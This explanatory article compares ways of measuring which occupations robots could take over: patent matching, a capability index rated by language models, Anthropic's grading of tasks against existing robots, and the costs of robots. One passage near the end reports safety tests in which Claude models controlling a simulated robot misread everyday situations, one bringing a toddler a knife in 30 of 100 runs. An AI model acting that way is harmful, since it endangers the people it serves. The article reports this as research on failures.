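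## Measures of exposure to robots

Researchers have used patents, lists of robot capabilities, and demonstrations of working machines to estimate which manual work robots could do. The patents mostly describe machines of past decades, the lists include machines that engineers still hope to build, and the demonstrations show what exists now. Repairers and dentists can therefore rank high in exposure in one study and low in another.

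### Matching patents to tasks

In 2019 the economist Michael Webb measured exposure to robots by comparing the text of robot patents, which describe what the inventions do, with O*NET's descriptions of workers' tasks. A program can find wording they share, and Webb combined these overlaps into a score for each occupation. If many robot patents mention welding metal parts, for example, welders score high.

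Montobbio et al. (2023) narrowed the search to robot patents that aim to save labour, because some robots, such as toys, do not replace workers. They compared O*NET's tasks with the definitions of those patents' technical categories rather than with the patents' text.

Sartor and colleagues point out that Webb's score reflects older robots, mostly programmed machines that did structured, repetitive work in factories. A patent also doesn't show that the machine worked or that anybody bought it. Patent scores are therefore better for studying how earlier robots affected jobs than for identifying which jobs newer robots might affect.

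### Linking robot capabilities to human abilities

In October 2026, Sartor and colleagues published an index that starts from what robots might be able to do. They adapted the method that Felten and colleagues had used for AI:

1. They used the language model Gemini to extract robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and government documents and merge them into a list of 16.
2. A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, from four perspectives, such as those of a robotics engineer and an occupational therapist. The average rating divided by 4 is the pair's score, between 0 and 1.
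3. They added up the 16 scores for each ability a to get its total, Rₐ.
4. They calculated a weighted average of these totals for each occupation:

   exposure = Σₐ (Rₐ × wₐ) ÷ Σₐ wₐ

The weight wₐ is (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7), where importance and level are O*NET's ratings of ability a in that occupation. The results were then standardised across 774 occupations.

The 16 capabilities fall into eight domains:

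| Domain | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Grasping, dexterous handling, using tools, handling soft or unpredictable objects |
| Movement | Travelling over ground, travelling through air or water |
| Navigation | Mapping and locating itself, planning a path |
| Perception | Seeing, sensing touch and force |
| Reasoning | Working out how to do a task |
| Interaction with people | Communicating, giving physical help |
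| Group behaviour | Coordinating with other robots |
| Self-management | Maintaining itself, carrying out a mission independently |

The instructions told the model to assume that the robot already had each capability and to ignore cost and current technology. A total could reach 16, but most are much lower:

| Ability | Total, Rₐ |
|---|---|
| Spatial orientation | 11.75 |
| Depth perception | 8.35 |
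| Manual dexterity | 7.00 |
| Finger dexterity | 4.51 |
| Static strength | 3.51 |
| Stamina | 2.08 |
| Written expression | 0.31 |

If an occupation needed only manual dexterity and written expression, with three-quarters of the weight on dexterity, its exposure before standardising would be 0.75 × 7.00 + 0.25 × 0.31 = 5.33. It would be 1.98 if writing had three-quarters of the weight instead.

Pile-driver operators have the highest exposure, followed by sewing machine operators, hand sewers and operators of logging equipment. University teachers of foreign languages have the lowest. The rest of the bottom twenty are mostly other university teachers, but also include telemarketers and door-to-door sellers.

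To see which kinds of job are most exposed, Sartor and colleagues sorted occupations by several characteristics and divided each list into twenty equal groups:

| Characteristic | Average exposure, lowest group | Average exposure, highest group | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage | 0.23 | −0.65 | −0.42 |
| Required education | 0.85 | −1.22 | −0.71 |
| Weight on creative abilities | 1.29 | −1.07 | −0.85 |
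| Share of women | 1.11 | −0.48 | −0.55 |

Occupations exposed to robots tend to be low-paid, but exposure is more strongly linked to low education than to low pay. One likely reason is that some physical jobs, such as operating a crane, pay fairly well without requiring a degree.

### Why the order is nearly the reverse of exposure to AI

Sartor and colleagues compared their index with the language-model version of the Felten index. Across 22 groups of occupations, the rank correlation is −0.93. These are some of the groups, using only the occupations whose codes matched:

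| Group | Exposure to robots | Exposure to language models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1.01 | −0.73 |
| Production | 0.98 | −0.80 |
| Food preparation and serving | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Office and administrative support | −0.69 | 0.69 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

Much of this reversal results from how the two indices are calculated. Both average over the same 52 abilities, so moving weight from mental to physical abilities usually lowers the language model score and raises the robot score.

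The list of robot capabilities has little effect on how the index ranks occupations. Sartor and colleagues also built a simpler index, which scores each of the 19 abilities that involve strength or control of movement as 1 and every other ability as 0. Before standardising, an occupation's score is the share of its ability weight that is physical. This index uses no information about robots, yet its rank correlation with the full index is 0.93. For most occupations, the robot index is therefore close to a measure of how manual the work is.

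The two measures differ for a few occupations. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers rank higher on the full index because they need spatial orientation and depth perception. Dancers and fitness trainers rank lower because stamina has little connection with robot capabilities.

### What happens without dexterity

Removing a capability from the list and recalculating the index shows how much the ranking depends on that capability. When dexterous handling is removed, the average occupation moves by only 1.2 percentile points, and 5% of the occupations in the most exposed tenth drop out of it. When all four manipulation capabilities are removed, the average occupation moves by 11.6 points, and 36% of the top tenth drop out.

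For manual dexterity, for example, each of the four manipulation capabilities contributes 1.00 to the total of 7.00. Removing one leaves 6.00, and removing all four leaves 3.00.

The index adds capabilities together, so it cannot represent a task that needs several at once, as Sartor and colleagues acknowledge. To fasten a small screw, for example, a robot has to see the screw, hold it and turn it, and it fails if it can't do all three. The small effect of removing dexterous handling is therefore not evidence that robots could do manual work without it.

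The size of the effect also depends on how finely the list divides each domain. When Sartor and colleagues averaged the capabilities within each domain instead of adding them, removing manipulation moved the average occupation by 17.5 points, and removing movement moved it by 16.9. In the published index, removing movement moved it by 3.8 points.

### Why the index gives only an order

These scores are standardised, so they only measure exposure relative to the average occupation. Construction's score of 1.12 is well above average, but it doesn't show how much construction work a robot could do.

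The model's ratings seem too low. Sartor and colleagues asked seven people to rate 50 of the pairs, and their average rating was higher than the model's for 82% of the pairs. The two sets of ratings ranked the pairs similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Lyu and Thompson found the same pattern in other model ratings. A second language model, Qwen3-14B, also gave higher ratings on average but produced nearly the same scores for occupations.

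Sartor and colleagues' index can't set a maximum for the effect of physical automation, because a standardised score doesn't correspond to any amount of work. They describe it as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work, since cost, regulation and technical problems would all reduce the effect. Their counts of workers don't measure an amount of work that could be automated either. They find that 18% of workers are in industries with high exposure to robots and 43% in industries with high exposure to AI, where "high" means more than half a standard deviation above the average industry. These percentages don't show that AI could do more than twice as much work as robots, because they depend on where the large employers fall in each ranking, and schools and hospitals rank low for robots.

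### Judging each task against existing robots

Estimating an amount of work requires judging each task. In September 2026, Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff of Anthropic published a study of what robots can already do. They define robots as autonomous physical machines that sense and act, so a driverless taxi is a robot but a crane steered by a person is not.

A language model rated whether robots that somebody has demonstrated can perform each physical task in O*NET. The ratings distinguish four grades by the setting in which the robot can work:

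| Grade | Where a robot can do the task | Example of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nowhere yet | – |
| 1 | Only in a place designed for robots | Factory assembly line |
| 2 | In a reasonably orderly workplace | Warehouse |
| 3 | In unpredictable surroundings | Public road |

Anthropic counts 46% of working hours as physical work. Today's robots can do about three-quarters of that work (34% of all hours) but not the rest (12% of all hours).

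Robots could do most of the work in the 34% only in limited settings. A task counts even if the employer would first have to rebuild the workplace around the robot, so the figure is much larger than the share of work robots could take over in existing workplaces.

The study also gives each occupation a score from 0 to 3, weighting its tasks by time. Assuming that this score is the average grade, it can hide large differences, as in this invented example:

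| | Time at grade 3 | Time at grade 1 | Remaining time, at grade 0 | Score | Work robots can do somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation J | 30% | 0% | 70% | 0.9 | 30% |
| Occupation K | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |

A robot could do nearly all of K's work, but only in a purpose-built factory. It could do a third of J's work almost anywhere.

Anthropic finds that about 80% of work, by time, is exposed to either robots or language models. The rest is highly interpersonal or needs physical skills that robots lack. Only 12% of working time is physical work that robots can't do, so non-physical work must make up at least 8 percentage points of the unexposed 20%.

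By this measure, robots' abilities have grown slowly. Anthropic estimates that in an average year, only about 2% of the remaining physical work has come within their reach. At that rate, the share of physical work they can do would rise from 74% to only about 79% in ten years. Developers of general-purpose robots are trying to make progress faster than this trend.

### Drivers, warehouse workers, nurses and repairers

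The two 2026 studies agree about drivers and warehouse workers but not about repairers:

| Workers | Sartor and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Heavy truck drivers rank 7th of 774 occupations | High exposure |
| Warehouse workers | Drivers of forklifts and similar vehicles rank 6th | High exposure |
| Nurses | Healthcare practitioners as a group score 0.06, close to average | Low exposure |
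| Repairers | Installation and repair occupations as a group score 0.92, well above average | Low exposure for general repair |

Repair needs dexterity, spatial awareness and tools, so it ranks high when the researcher assumes that robots have all the listed capabilities. Anthropic asked what existing robots can do, and those robots can do little general repair even in highly controlled surroundings. Nurses score near the average on the other index, probably because their work combines physical abilities with reasoning and communication, which affect the score in opposite directions.

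Sartor and colleagues report the same difference for dentists, oral surgeons and optometrists, who score high on the researchers' index but near zero on Anthropic's. Bank tellers and casino cashiers score higher on Anthropic's index, perhaps because machines that count and dispense cash already exist.

Across all 774 occupations, the rank correlation between the two indices is 0.78. In a sample of 332 occupations, Webb's patent score correlates at 0.79 with the index based on capabilities and at 0.70 with the one from Anthropic. This agreement is weaker support for the measures than it looks, because all of them separate physical jobs from desk jobs. Comparing them within physical jobs would be a harder test.

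The task ratings come from Anthropic, which sells language models and so has a commercial interest in how people and governments view automation, although it's hard to say which result would suit it best. Anthropic published its scores for each occupation, which let Sartor and colleagues compare them with their own. That comparison supports the broad ranking but doesn't test the 34% or the cost estimates.

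### Exposure and fifty years of wages

Anthropic also finds that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs with high exposure to robots than in other jobs. The exposure scores are based on robots from 2026, so this finding is consistent with robots having replaced workers but doesn't establish it. For example, driving scores high because driverless vehicles exist now, but those vehicles cannot explain what happened to drivers' pay in the 1980s. Imports and weaker trade unions may have affected many of the same occupations.

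Studies of actual robot use provide better evidence of cause. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets across the United States. They calculated each area's exposure from advances in robotics in each industry and the number of local people that industry employed. One more industrial robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The most exposed areas had followed similar trends to other areas before 1990, so an older local decline is a less likely explanation.

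Local averages can hide who gains and who loses. In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) followed workers in the Netherlands from 2009 to 2020. When firms adopted robots, blue-collar workers doing replaceable tasks had lower earnings and employment, while other workers gained. An occupation's manual score would capture only part of this, because the effect depends on which tasks robots take over and which firms buy them.

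### What a robot costs

Robots can do 34% of job tasks, but Anthropic estimates that they are cost-competitive for just 0.3%. Applied to the 155.5 million jobs in OEWS, those shares equal the work of about 53 million people and about 470,000 people, respectively. Packing is one of the few areas where robots are cost-competitive, and according to 최, they can do 97% of packing tasks.

If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, the study estimates that the competitive share will take 40 years to reach 10%. 최 gives that rate as about 3% a year. Over 40 years it would cut prices by about 70%, since 0.97⁴⁰ ≈ 0.30. A faster fall would bring the date much closer, assuming that wages and robots' abilities stay the same:

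| Fall in robot prices each year | Years until prices are 70% lower |
|---|---|
| 3% | 40 |
| 5% | 24 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 20% | Between 5 and 6 |

The 40-year figure therefore depends mostly on robot prices, and a price trend from decades of modest sales may not hold if companies start to mass-produce robots. However, a further 20% price cut would raise the share of working time in which robots are competitive to only 0.8%.

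The price of the machine is just one part of the cost. A simple formula for the cost of replacing one hour of human work is:

c = (P ÷ L + U) ÷ (H × v)

Here P is the price of the robot, including installation, and L is the number of years it lasts. U is the yearly cost of upkeep and supervision, H is the number of hours it works in a year, and v is its speed compared with a person's. Suppose a robot costs $100,000, lasts five years and needs $10,000 of upkeep a year:

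| Use | Hours a year | Speed | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift | 2,000 | Same as a person | $15 |
| Three shifts | 6,000 | Same as a person | $5 |
| One shift | 2,000 | Half a person's | $30 |

The same machine can cost $5 or $30 an hour, depending on how much work it does. Cutting its price by 20% would lower an hourly cost of $15 only to $13, because upkeep stays the same. Sartor and colleagues note that the cost and time of fitting robots into a workplace remain major barriers compared with the hardware. They expect general-purpose robots to reduce these costs if they can learn new tasks without much programming.

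Published estimates of a robot's hourly cost vary even more, from $2 to $35 (Minevich 2026, *Does a robot cost $2 or $35 an hour?*). Average pay is about $15 an hour for American fast food and counter workers and about $31 in construction, before benefits and employers' taxes. At $2 an hour, a robot would cost far less than either wage, and at $35 it would cost more than both. Any forecast of the first manual jobs robots will take over therefore needs to state the robot hourly cost it assumes.

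Another problem is that employers hire people for whole jobs. Robots with cameras can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks the finished work. Automating these tasks as well would cost about five times as much as employing a person, according to 최. If a firm has one welder who welds half the time, a welding robot may save it very little, since somebody still has to do the rest of the job.

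A larger firm with ten such welders could buy robots for the welding and keep five people for everything else. An estimate that counts a job only if a robot could do all of it would therefore understate how much large firms could automate. Pricing each task separately would overstate how much small firms could.

### Hands, demonstrations and deployment

The low exposure of nurses and repairers suggests that dexterity still limits what robots can do, as Frey and Osborne argued in 2013. 최's list of remaining obstacles includes handling objects as precisely as a human hand, regulation, customers' preferences and reacting to conditions on site. Sartor and colleagues write that humanoid robots have not yet been shown to do meaningful manipulation tasks, but think this could improve substantially in a short time.

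The software that controls robots is improving. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the best robot-specific models at manipulation. Better software helps a robot use the hands it has, but it can't add a sense of touch or strengthen weak fingers.

Dexterity is also of limited use to a robot that misunderstands its surroundings. As part of a research programme at Anthropic, Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when they read a description of the situation, but often failed to understand it when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The tests were meant to provoke failures, so the rates don't predict what would happen in a real home, but they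 suggest that care work requires understanding the situation as well as dexterity.

An index that counts a task as possible once a robot has demonstrated it may overstate what robots can do. Newman (2026) warns in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid difficulties. Even a 99% success rate may be too low for unattended work. At that rate, a robot that packs 500 boxes a shift would spoil five, and someone would have to find and fix them.

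Forecasts of household robots have also been poor. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who predicted in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020.

Production plans are now much larger than past sales. Palihapitiya (2026), in *Physical AI*, reports that Tesla has begun early production on a line designed to make a million of its Optimus humanoids a year. At full speed, the line would take less than three days to match all makers' 2025 sales of full-size humanoids, which were therefore below about 8,200. Palihapitiya is a technology investor, and a line's planned capacity is not evidence that the robots can do useful work or that anyone will buy them. If Tesla sold a million a year, all in the United States, and each did the work of one full-time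 employee, one year's output could do about 0.6% of the country's jobs.

Robots designed for one job may matter more for manual work than humanoids do. Travis Kalanick, whose company Atoms raised $1.7 billion in 2026, argues that industrial work needs such specialized machines, and sees humanoids as suited to small-scale tasks in places built for people. If he is right, a count of humanoids would miss much of the automation in factories and warehouses.
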